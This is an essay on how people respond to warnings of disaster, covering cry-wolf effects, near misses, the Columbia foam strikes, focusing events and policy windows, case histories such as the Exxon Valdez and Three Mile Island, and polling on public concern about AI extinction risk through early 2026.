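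Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share than similar tornadoes did elsewhere. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and the length of notice had about equally large effects on casualties. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

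They had no information on what people did when they heard the warnings. Areas with many false alarms could also differ from others in ways the statistics did not capture, such as how easily people can reach a solid shelter. Trainor and colleagues measured behaviour more directly by interviewing people within a month of a warning. A county's official share of false alarms helped to predict whether people there had taken protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were.

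This is odd if people stop responding because they have noticed that the warnings are unreliable. Perhaps the public and the Weather Service count false alarms differently. Nobody tells residents when a warning was officially false, and Trainor and colleagues found that people's definitions of a false alarm varied widely. A family that spends an hour in the basement while a tornado destroys a barn in the next county may think the warning was right. People might also pick up a casual attitude to warnings from their neighbours without counting false alarms themselves. Or something else about these counties may explain the behaviour.

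Most older research found no cry-wolf effect. In July 1996 Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina instead, so some South Carolinians had evacuated unnecessarily. When Hurricane Fran approached less than two months later, the earlier evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions, according to a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter that Dillon describes in *Close encounters*. Trainor and colleagues list similar findings for floods and tornadoes.

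People may forgive false alarms more easily for hurricanes than for tornadoes. Anyone in South Carolina could see on television that Bertha was real and where it had gone, while a tornado siren may be followed by ordinary rain. LeClerc cites research in which people tolerated false alarms better when they could see what had caused them. That would help explain why the hurricane and tornado results differ, though the studies also differ in whether they measured deaths, actions or opinions. The evidence better supports a cry-wolf effect for tornadoes than a general rule that people stop listening after a few false alarms.

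### What a stated probability changes

In the road-salting experiment, some students also saw the chance of freezing (for example, 25%) beside the recommendation. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions. According to PR Newswire, showing the chance of freezing improved both more than reducing false alarms did.

In LeClerc's earlier experiments, recommendations alone did little good. Students followed the computer's advice for an average of only three nights before ignoring some of it, and explaining how it worked did not help. Students who saw probabilities trusted the forecasts more, even when the forecasts were less accurate. He suggests that when a forecast states a probability, a warm night afterwards seems less like an error and the forecaster seems more honest. A probability also lets people apply their own tolerance for risk. Students who began with a run of poor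 forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

If a warning includes a probability, the audience can also work out how much a quiet year should count against the warner. Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that an engineer is right about a weak dam, and that the dam is almost certain to hold if she is wrong. If she gave it a 95% chance of failing this year and it holds, they should now think there is only about a 2% chance that she was right. If she gave it a 5% chance, their estimate should fall only to 29%. If she said only that the dam was dangerous, listeners have to guess how likely she thought a failure was, and some will count the quiet year as a failed prediction even if she meant that a failure was unlikely.

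An expert could abuse this by giving every imaginable disaster a 5% chance, since no single quiet year would prove her wrong. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet suggests recording people's predictions and scoring them. If 100 separate dangers each have a 5% chance of happening, about five should happen. If none does, the expert has probably been exaggerating.

### Why experts keep quiet

False alarms also affect the people who would have to give the next warning. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants on why people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters. In these studies, the main reason was fear of looking alarmist and being blamed for wasted money if nothing happened.

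In one study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a new virus emerging within three years and killing millions. They could call for a $10 billion vaccine programme, which would be wasted if the virus never appeared. Half would have to give the warning under their own names, and half could give it anonymously. Both groups were told that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to warn was 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group, while average worry about blame was 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

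Another study compared a storm that had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people with one that had a 99% chance of killing 1 million. The expected number of deaths was about the same, but participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously about the unlikely storm. Elected local officials in the United States also preferred anonymity more strongly when a loss of revenue was unlikely but large. A sample of 500 AI researchers expected more criticism for warning of an unlikely major harm from AI than of a likely smaller one.

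These comparisons changed the size of the disaster along with its probability, so probability alone may not have caused the difference. A claim that 100 million people may die sounds extreme at any probability. The participants were also imagining what they would do. Most of the differences were well under one point on the scale, and in the virus study, average willingness to warn in public was still above the midpoint.

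The fear of blame has some basis. Caviola and colleagues found that people, including judges and lawyers, thought a decision to warn was less justified if the disaster had not occurred. That judgment is unfair to an expert who said that the disaster was unlikely. She can partly protect herself by stating how likely the danger is, because people blamed mistaken warners less, and trusted them more, if they had done so. False alarms also do not always provoke hostility, as White and Eiser found with managers who were open about theirs.

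Officials may delay or play down flood or bushfire warnings because they think the public is getting tired of them, according to *‘Deaf Ears’* (Mackie, 2016). If the cry-wolf effect is weaker than officials believe, this caution leads to deaths without preserving much trust.

In studies by Caviola and colleagues, people were more willing to warn when they had objective evidence and when someone else had already spoken up. An accident can provide both, so warnings may increase afterwards partly because experts who were already worried now feel safe saying so. In that case, the number of experts who speak out after an accident is larger than the number who changed their minds, and their earlier silence was weak evidence that they saw no danger.

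Caviola and colleagues recommend systems that let experts warn anonymously. These would probably bring out some useful warnings, but the public could not check an anonymous expert's record. An organisation that knew the experts' identities could score the accuracy of their warnings without publishing their names.

### Near misses

For South Carolina, Hurricane Bertha was a near miss as well as a false alarm. It would have done serious damage there if its track had been slightly different. People can draw opposite conclusions from a near miss, depending on whether they focus on how close the danger came or on the fact that no harm followed.

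*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports two experiments. In the first, participants decided whether to buy flood insurance for a house, and those who learned that the house had been through a near miss were less likely to buy insurance. In the second, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane. The researchers varied the probability of damage they gave participants, but a past escape still made people less willing to leave.

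Professional risk analysts and specialists in natural disasters reacted the same way as the general public, according to Newswise.

Some near misses are real evidence of safety. A house that has stood through five hurricanes while its neighbours lost their roofs is probably well built. But if it survived because the tree beside it happened to fall the other way, the owner has learned that trees can fall there and has no evidence that the house is sturdy. Dillon and colleagues define a near miss as an escape due to good fortune, and by that definition their participants were wrong to take comfort from it. Outside an experiment, people often cannot tell how much of an escape was luck.

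The effect reverses if people see the near miss as a disaster that almost happened. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found this in decisions about evacuating from a hurricane, going on a cruise during hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Dillon calls the reassuring kind of near miss "resilient" and the alarming kind "vulnerable". People are more likely to see a near miss as resilient if they read that the storm did no damage, and as vulnerable if they read about the harm it nearly did. Most near misses can be described either way, and so can the AI incidents of 2026.

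Dillon thinks that a near miss changes how bad people expect the event to be, but has much less effect on how likely they think it is. If she is right, stating a probability, which helps so much with false alarms, will not be enough after a near miss. Someone who believes that another hurricane has a 30% chance of arriving, but that the last one was nothing to worry about, will stay at home. An official would do better to describe the damage the last storm would have done if it had come ashore 30 km further south. But this evidence comes from decisions about imaginary houses and storms, and Dillon notes that nobody has established which interpretation of a near miss people adopt when they disagree and have to decide together. NASA's managers and engineers faced that situation in January 2003.

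### The foam strikes before Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a suitcase-sized piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit its left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and Columbia broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

Foam had been coming off the tank for more than 20 years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found that it had happened on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. NASA's original design rules did not allow debris from the tank to hit the shuttle. But shuttles kept landing safely with damage that technicians could repair, and managers came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. Foam from the same part of the tank, a ramp at the base of a strut, had come off on at least six earlier flights.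 On the most recent, in October 2002, it dented a booster rocket. Managers asked for a study of the problem, and before the study was finished they launched two more missions, the second of which was Columbia's.

The managers treated a long series of near misses as evidence of resilience. They knew that foam would probably hit a shuttle again, but after so many safe landings they no longer expected a strike to do serious harm. Dillon describes the same change in people who have escaped a hurricane. The record justified much less confidence, because even if every loss of foam from the ramp had carried a 1 in 10 chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still have been a 53% chance of six safe landings in a row.

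Some engineers were more worried. While Columbia was in orbit, they tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain any. The managers' view seemed more reasonable then than it does in hindsight, because foam is very light and many people at NASA found it hard to believe that it could break the wing's hard carbon panels. Like Smith Dharmasaroja's warning, the case is famous because disaster followed, so it cannot show how often such confidence is justified. But NASA could have tested what foam could do instead of relying on its record of safe landings. When investigators fired a piece of foam at one of the carbon panels in July 2003, it made a hole about 40 cm across.

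## When an event turns a warning into law

After the Columbia disaster, NASA began inspecting the shuttles' heat shields much more closely and took steps to stop foam from damaging the wings. An agency can make changes like these on its own authority, but a new law needs a bill and a majority willing to pass it. A disaster can therefore change most people's minds about a danger without changing the law.

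### Three streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered the best-known explanation of when laws change in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three mostly independent "streams". The problem stream consists of the problems competing for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and criticise each other's, often for years. The politics stream covers who is in office, what interest groups want and what politicians think the public mood is.

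A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will come together. Even then, someone has to persuade officials that the proposal solves the problem. Kingdon called people who do this "policy entrepreneurs".

Attention can move to a new problem within days, but specialists take much longer to work out a solution and get others used to the idea. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that most windows for policy change close before anyone can use them. Public concern fades after an accident, so people who start drafting a bill that day are usually too late.

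To illustrate how much an event might help, suppose that in an ordinary year there is a 20% chance that a problem has officials' attention, a 50% chance that an acceptable proposal exists and a 30% chance that the politics are favourable. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3%. An accident that guarantees attention raises this fivefold to 15%, but failure is still much more likely than success. If specialists had already prepared an acceptable proposal, the chance after the accident would be 30%. The gain could be larger still, because an accident may also improve the politics, for example by embarrassing the companies that opposed a law.

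By this reasoning, experts whose warning is being ignored can still do something useful by drafting the law they would want after an accident.

### Which events count

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem, but also for a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, call his definition imprecise. It is broad enough to include a senator's illness, which makes it hard to say what it excludes.

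Thomas Birkland proposed a stricter definition in *After Disaster* (1997), which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He defines a "potential focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals possible future harm, to a particular area or group. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time, because officials who hear first can prepare their explanation before anyone asks for one.

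In lecture slides called *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), Birkland listed the factors he expected to determine how much attention a disaster gets: deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, the amount of news coverage, the number of groups that join the discussion, and whether they criticise existing policy. The last two are about people's reactions, so two equally destructive disasters can have very different political effects.

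### Earthquakes and hurricanes

Birkland found such a difference between earthquakes and hurricanes when he examined what witnesses talked about in testimony to Congress. Witnesses testifying about a specific earthquake or hurricane talked mainly about relief for the victims. When the testimony concerned no specific disaster, hurricane witnesses still talked mainly about relief, but earthquake witnesses talked mainly about the national programme to reduce earthquake damage.

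Earthquake experts had long been organised, and they kept prevention on the agenda between disasters. Scientists founded the Seismological Society of America in 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake, and structural engineers later formed a large profession with its own research institute. One of their allies, the geophysicist Frank Press, became President Jimmy Carter's science adviser. Congress passed a national earthquake law in 1977. Hurricane specialists were fewer and had less influence, and a similar national programme for wind damage began only in 2004.

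The testimony is weaker evidence for the influence of experts than it looks. Congress regularly holds hearings on programmes that it funds, and for most of this period it had an earthquake programme to discuss but no hurricane programme. Birkland lists other differences between the hazards. Nobody can forecast earthquakes, so people dread them more and cannot rely on evacuating. Large earthquakes have repeatedly struck one state, California, while hurricanes are spread along two coasts. Engineers can strengthen a building against an earthquake, but protection against hurricanes often requires unpopular limits on where people may build. A comparison of only two hazards cannot show how much of the difference is due to the experts.

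Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992, was the exception. It revealed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of building codes, and exposed insurers to huge losses. Florida changed its building rules and created a state catastrophe fund. In 1999 it added a programme that spent $10 million a year on reducing future damage. A sufficiently destructive event can apparently make up for a weak group of experts, though the national programme came only twelve years after the hurricane.

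### Finding an event for every law

Birkland matched California's earthquake laws to the events that he thought had triggered them:

| Earthquake | Laws that followed, with the year he gives |
|---|---|
| Long Beach, 1933 | Safer school buildings (1933) |
| San Fernando, 1971 | Limits on building along faults (1972), hospital safety (1973), a state seismic safety commission (1975) |
| Mexico City, 1985 | Safer emergency service buildings (1986) |
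| Loma Prieta, 1989 | Money to strengthen public buildings (1990), mapping of seismic hazards (1990) |
| Northridge, 1994 | Strengthening or replacement of hospitals (1994) |

One could object that scholars call an event "focusing" only after a law has passed. The Mexico City earthquake happened in another country, and Birkland traces the 1977 national law partly to an Alaskan earthquake 13 years earlier. If events that distant in place or time count, scholars can find an earthquake to explain almost any earthquake law.

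The word "potential" in Birkland's definition partly answers this. Researchers can tell whether an event was sudden, rare and harmful without knowing what Congress did next, so they can list every event that qualifies and count those that changed nothing. DeLeo and colleagues say that many disasters do not trigger the kind of mobilisation that changes the agenda. School shootings, for example, get enormous attention but seldom lead to new laws. Each side of the debate uses the attention to promote its own explanation and keep out the other's.

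Researchers also need to know how often laws pass when no disaster has occurred. Suppose 20 disasters fit the definition, and a relevant law followed within two years in 8 cases. If a relevant law passes in a quarter of all two-year periods without a disaster, one would expect 5 laws anyway, and the disasters would explain only about 3 of the 8. Researchers cannot make this comparison from a list that starts with the laws.

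Kingdon's streams have the same weakness, because after a law has passed it is easy to conclude that political will must have existed. Evidence recorded before the event is more convincing, and the history of American oil spill law contains plenty of it.

### The Exxon Valdez

Just after midnight on 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons (42 million litres) of crude oil.

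Local people had warned for years of a large spill. Fishermen in the town of Cordova had opposed building the tanker terminal at Valdez. Dan Lawn, a state inspector, had complained that the oil companies were cutting back their clean-up equipment. On the evening before the spill, the marine biologist Riki Ott, who fished for salmon in the area, told a meeting in Valdez by telephone that a big spill was bound to happen eventually. The sociologist Lee Clarke studied the companies' clean-up plans in *Mission Improbable* and found them unrealistic. He called plans of this kind "fantasy documents", because they have no chance of working but reassure people that somebody is in control. The plan for the sound promised equipment at the ship within about five hours, but the equipment took more than twelve hours to arrive.

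A proposal was also ready. Since the mid-1970s, Congress had considered bills to replace a patchwork of rules on who pays for an oil spill. In 1986 it created a trust fund for clean-up costs but did not authorise anyone to spend the money. The main dispute was about state law. Many members of the House of Representatives wanted a single national limit on what a shipowner would have to pay, but senators from coastal states refused to give up their states' right to demand more.

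An earlier spill had not settled the issue. The tanker Argo Merchant broke up off Massachusetts in December 1976 and lost more than 7 million gallons, but the wind blew most of the oil out to sea. The oil from the Exxon Valdez came ashore along more than 1,000 miles of coast, and television viewers saw dying otters and seabirds. In June 1989, three more vessels spilled oil in American waters within about a day.

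The Senate passed a bill in August 1989 and the House passed one in November. After settling their differences, both approved the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990 with no votes against it. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August, nearly 17 months after the spill. The states kept their right to set higher liability, as those who had resisted the House's version wanted. The law raised the national liability limits and opened the trust fund. It also required realistic clean-up plans and double hulls on tankers, phased in over the following 25 years.

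Birkland credits public outrage over the visible damage from the Exxon Valdez spill with ending the fourteen-year deadlock. The case for this is good, because the proposal and the dispute both existed before the spill and no settlement had been reached. The other spills of 1989 and 1990 probably helped too.

People also had to agree on what the accident showed. Birkland notes that people variously blamed it on an act of God, a drunken captain or government interference. If the captain had been the whole problem, stricter licensing would have been enough. Congress did tighten the rules on alcohol, but it also acted on weaknesses that local people had described, such as poor clean-up equipment. Most of the text on liability, however, came from people in Washington who had been working on it since long before the spill, so we can't conclude from the law that legislators had come to trust Ott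 or Lawn.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but around 140,000 people left the area.

A warning from inside the industry had also preceded this accident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote in February 1978 that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. He wanted the company to send plant operators new instructions. The company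 still had not sent them when Three Mile Island failed thirteen months later.

Dunn's proposal was inexpensive and specific, but it was a matter for engineers. Congress was divided over the much larger question of whether the country should have nuclear power at all. Opponents asked for a halt to new construction permits, which both chambers voted down in 1979. Supporters wanted faster licensing. Congress had no long-pending bill that a majority could accept, whereas it would have one on oil spills in 1989.

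The accident was a near miss, so supporters could say that the containment building had worked, and opponents could say that the country had come close to a catastrophe. Pictures couldn't settle the argument because there was almost no visible damage outside the plant. Birkland found that these intangible effects had less concrete results in an already highly polarised field.

In June 1980, 15 months after the Three Mile Island accident, Congress required emergency plans for nuclear plants. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny had recommended replacing the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission with an agency under a single head, but President Carter chose to give the NRC's chairman more power instead.

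After the Three Mile Island accident, regulators and companies did far more than Congress. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year and rewrote its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and compare their performance. That was much quicker than the oil spill law. Frightened companies could act without waiting for Congress to agree on nuclear power. So Three Mile Island looks like a strong focusing event if one counts changes to how people ran reactors, even though it led to little legislation.

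American reactor building had started to decline before the accident, although people often blame the accident for ending it as well. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and construction costs were rising. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered in the five years before the accident.

### The ozone hole

A scientific finding, like a disaster, can lead people to act on a warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight would break them apart there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer would cause more skin cancer.

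Eleven years later, in May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station was more than a third lower each spring than in earlier decades. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs. The treaty came 13 years after the warning but only 28 months after the ozone hole was reported, which suggests that the discovery was decisive.

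Efforts to regulate CFCs had begun before the discovery, however. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 because of the 1974 warning alone. In March 1985, two months before the British paper appeared, countries signed a convention in Vienna to protect the ozone layer, though it set no limits. An environmental group had sued to make the US government regulate CFCs, and the settlement set a deadline of 1987. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986, partly because it expected American rules that would not bind its foreign competitors.

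The hole was also difficult to use as evidence when the negotiators met. Molina and Rowland had predicted a slow, worldwide loss of ozone at high altitude, and nobody had predicted a sudden seasonal loss over Antarctica. Some scientists thought unusual winds or the solar cycle had caused the hole, so it was unclear how strongly it supported the warning about CFCs. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had set the hole aside for this reason. Aircraft measurements that strongly implicated CFCs became public two weeks after the signing.

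Still, the discovery probably made a difference. Talks on actual limits had failed before Vienna, and official estimates of the eventual ozone loss had been falling, so governments had little reason to hurry. The hole showed that the atmosphere could change much faster than the models implied. It also drew public attention, even though the negotiators had agreed to leave it out of their talks. Its effect is easier to see after 1987. Once scientists had confirmed the cause, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. They could do so quickly because the treaty already had a procedure for tightening its limits. The treaty eventually eliminated about 98% of the ozone-depleting substances in use.

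### Agreements between countries

Governments find it harder to agree with each other than to pass laws at home. An informal survey of past crises, written for readers who hope an AI accident would bring governments together, compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. It suggested that an international agreement is more likely when the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders, a respected international body already exists, a workable solution is available, and the main governments have reasons to cooperate.

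Chernobyl met all five. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, before the Soviet Union had admitted the accident. By the end of September, governments had adopted two binding conventions, one requiring countries to notify others of a nuclear accident and the other covering emergency help. Five months is very fast for a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a body within the United Nations system, could call a meeting that both sides of the Cold War would attend. It had also published voluntary guidelines on the same two subjects after Three Mile Island, so negotiators had a text to start from.

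Three Mile Island had produced no treaty, because the harm stayed inside the United States. But it contributed to the agency's guidelines, and the industry institute it led to later became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators. An event that seems to have changed little may therefore have supplied the proposal taken up after the next one. DeLeo and colleagues cite supporting research by Kristin O'Donovan, who found that repeated experience of the same problem, rather than a single event, tended to open windows for policy change.

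The survey's five conditions are a useful checklist, but its four cases are a weak test of them. The cases were chosen because they were well documented and often came up in discussions of AI. Five conditions, each present or absent, make 32 combinations, so four cases cannot show which conditions matter. Anyone judging whether the politics were favourable also already knows whether a treaty followed. Fukushima is a partial check, since it received the same severity rating as Chernobyl and the same agency existed, yet governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. However, the notification treaty was already in place by 2011, so there may have been less left to agree on.

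### COVID-19

Many commentators called the COVID-19 pandemic a focusing event, but DeLeo and colleagues found that it met only part of Birkland's definition. The pandemic was harmful and relatively rare, but it was not sudden in the way an earthquake is, since almost two months passed between the first reports from China and the first known spread within American communities. It struck everywhere rather than in one area or group, and health officials knew of the virus at least a week before the public did.

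They also counted how often the New York Times and the Congressional Record, the official record of debates in Congress, mentioned new infectious diseases in each quarter from 1995 to 2020, and compared these counts with the number of cases in six outbreaks. COVID-19 dominated the mentions in both publications. The estimates use only nine months of data from the pandemic, but few people would doubt this finding.

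Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020. The first went from introduction to signature in two days, and a later one authorised $2 trillion. DeLeo and colleagues found that all eleven dealt with the effects of the pandemic, for example by paying for tests or lending money to small businesses. None aimed to prevent another pandemic. Congress did show a modest kind of learning when it corrected one of its programmes after businesses complained about the rules.

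This order may be reasonable, since people need help during an emergency and a plan for the next pandemic can wait. But attention may have faded by then. DeLeo and colleagues expected Congress to reform public health once the pandemic receded. In December 2022, Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness and made some changes to the national health agencies, but these reforms were much smaller than those that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The World Health Organization's members began work on a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and did not adopt one until May 2025. The United States took no part, and the countries postponed the rules on sharing samples of dangerous germs.

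The pandemic also shows that the definition leaves out some events that matter, since an event can dominate politics for a year without being sudden or local. DeLeo and colleagues propose sorting events by how quickly the cases build up and how long the effects last. A short crisis gets attention but leaves little time to learn from it. One that lasts for months may open several windows, though officials are likely to use them to deal with the crisis itself.

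### Laws and reports that teach nothing

Even a law that passes soon after a disaster may have little to do with what went wrong. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, Birkland (2009) applied Clarke's phrase "fantasy documents" to the reports officials write after a disaster. He argued that many of them are written to prove that somebody has "done something" and do not identify real causes or solutions.

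*Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, a later summary by Birkland, describes how governments usually respond to disasters. Sometimes the government changes the law with hardly any investigation, as the United States did with the Patriot Act, a surveillance and policing law passed within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. Sometimes it publishes a report that states the obvious or protects officials, as Birkland thinks the White House did after Hurricane Katrina. In other cases the reforms have little to do with the investigators' recommendations. For example, the president signed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security two days before the law that set up the September 11 commission. A careful investigation may also lead to nothing because of cost or opposition. Birkland counts a response as a full success only when a careful investigation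 leads to changes based on its findings, and his example is the Columbia board.

Birkland's argument complicates the advice to have a proposal ready. A ready proposal can pass quickly after an event, but its supporters wrote it beforehand and may push it whether or not the event supports it. The oil spill law fit the Exxon Valdez spill fairly well. As an example of a bad fit, Birkland cites the use of the September 11 attacks to argue for invading Iraq, which had nothing to do with the attacks.

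Birkland illustrated his patterns with selected examples, so it is hard to tell how common such failures are. *Lessons We Don't Learn*, a study of emergency responders, partly supports him, because it found that identifying lessons was fairly easy but learning from them was much harder. Stark (2019), in *Policy learning and the public inquiry*, disagrees with the view that inquiries are usually a waste of time, and argues that this pessimism rests on anecdotes and thin case studies. He conducted 100 interviews about four inquiries, in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and found that each had produced many valid lessons and led to several substantial reforms. However, he interviewed ministers, officials and people who had worked on the inquiries, many of whom had reason to think well of the results, and four inquiries may not be typical. The two views are compatible if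 formal public inquiries do better than reports that an agency writes about itself.

Officials who failed to act on a warning have a further reason to resist learning from the event, because supporting a reform can mean admitting fault. DeLeo and colleagues point out that an event becomes more influential when people claim it was unforeseeable, because the claim lets those responsible blame chance. They can then support a reform more easily. But the claim also denies that anyone gave a useful warning, so a government may adopt an expert's recommendation while insisting that nobody could have known.

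Action after an event can leave people less prepared for a different danger. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland argued that this happened to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates national help after disasters. Emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had responded reasonably well on September 11, so the attacks gave little reason to reorganise them. Congress still moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security, where terrorism took priority over floods and storms. By the time Hurricane Katrina reached New Orleans in August 2005, the government had spent nearly four years preparing for another terrorist attack. However, FEMA had already begun to decline under new leadership earlier in 2001, and Katrina might have overwhelmed any agency.

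## Whether the public believed AI warnings before and after the July 2026 attack

Hardly anyone outside Bert Dunn's company had heard his warning about reactor operators before the Three Mile Island accident. The best-known warnings about artificial intelligence were public from the start, and some of their signers ran the companies building it.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war in a one-sentence statement. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kestin and Soares, *Views on AI Existential Risk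 Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

That July, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the May statement in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. But people tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, and agreeing doesn't commit them to anything. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same statement.

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. It asked 20,810 adults soon after the March letter and repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reports a result from late 2024, and YouGov asked again in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

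| When | Number of people | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The series starts after the first letter, so it cannot show whether the letter raised concern. Concern fell by 10 points in less than two years and then rose by 9, all before the July 2026 attack, so a change of that size after the attack would not be enough to show that the attack caused it.

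### Crying wolf

Critics have accused AI experts of crying wolf. A common example is GPT-2, an early text-writing program that was much weaker than later systems. OpenAI withheld the full version in February 2019 for fear that people would misuse it, then released it in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The charge fits the 2023 letters less well, because neither predicted a disaster by a certain date and the May statement gave no probability. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares cite, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Three years without a disaster are very weak evidence against estimates that low, though people who had heard only the word "extinction" may have thought it was more likely or more imminent.

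The polls show little sign that a cry-wolf effect made the public stop listening. The fall in concern between 2023 and late 2024 could reflect such an effect, but it could also reflect fading attention or people getting used to chatbots. The recovery by April 2026 is harder to explain if the experts had lost their credibility.

### Testing messages in 2025

People concerned about extinction may still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which warnings would lead people to demand stronger rules on AI. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it).

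Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. On average, each person saw each message about three times, alongside different ones. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth of the six. All three messages about children did well, making them the most consistent. Focus groups showed a weakness in the jobs messages that was not visible in the scores. People cared a great deal about losing work to AI, but they seldom saw it as a political problem and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

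The scores are relative, so a message can come last and still persuade people. The participants also reported what would move them to act, which they may not know, and nobody checked whether they later signed a petition or called a politician. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can lower the theme's average, as a message about a chatbot therapist did for mental health.

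Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both of the 2023 letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents sued OpenAI over his conversations with its chatbot. His case seems to have raised public interest in regulation more than a statement signed by hundreds of experts did, although it concerned a different danger. However, searches measure curiosity, and people can be convinced of a danger without looking it up.

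Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk did badly in the message test because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about things outside their experience. The test did not separate these explanations. The researchers discuss one apparent exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They argue that people could believe in it because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. By that reasoning, warnings about AI would become easier to believe once people had a real example in mind.

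### Opinion in the first half of 2026

Americans were turning against AI before the attack. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in May 2026, nearly back to its 2023 level of 40% after two years of improving attitudes. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79%. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a larger rise on a similar question, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

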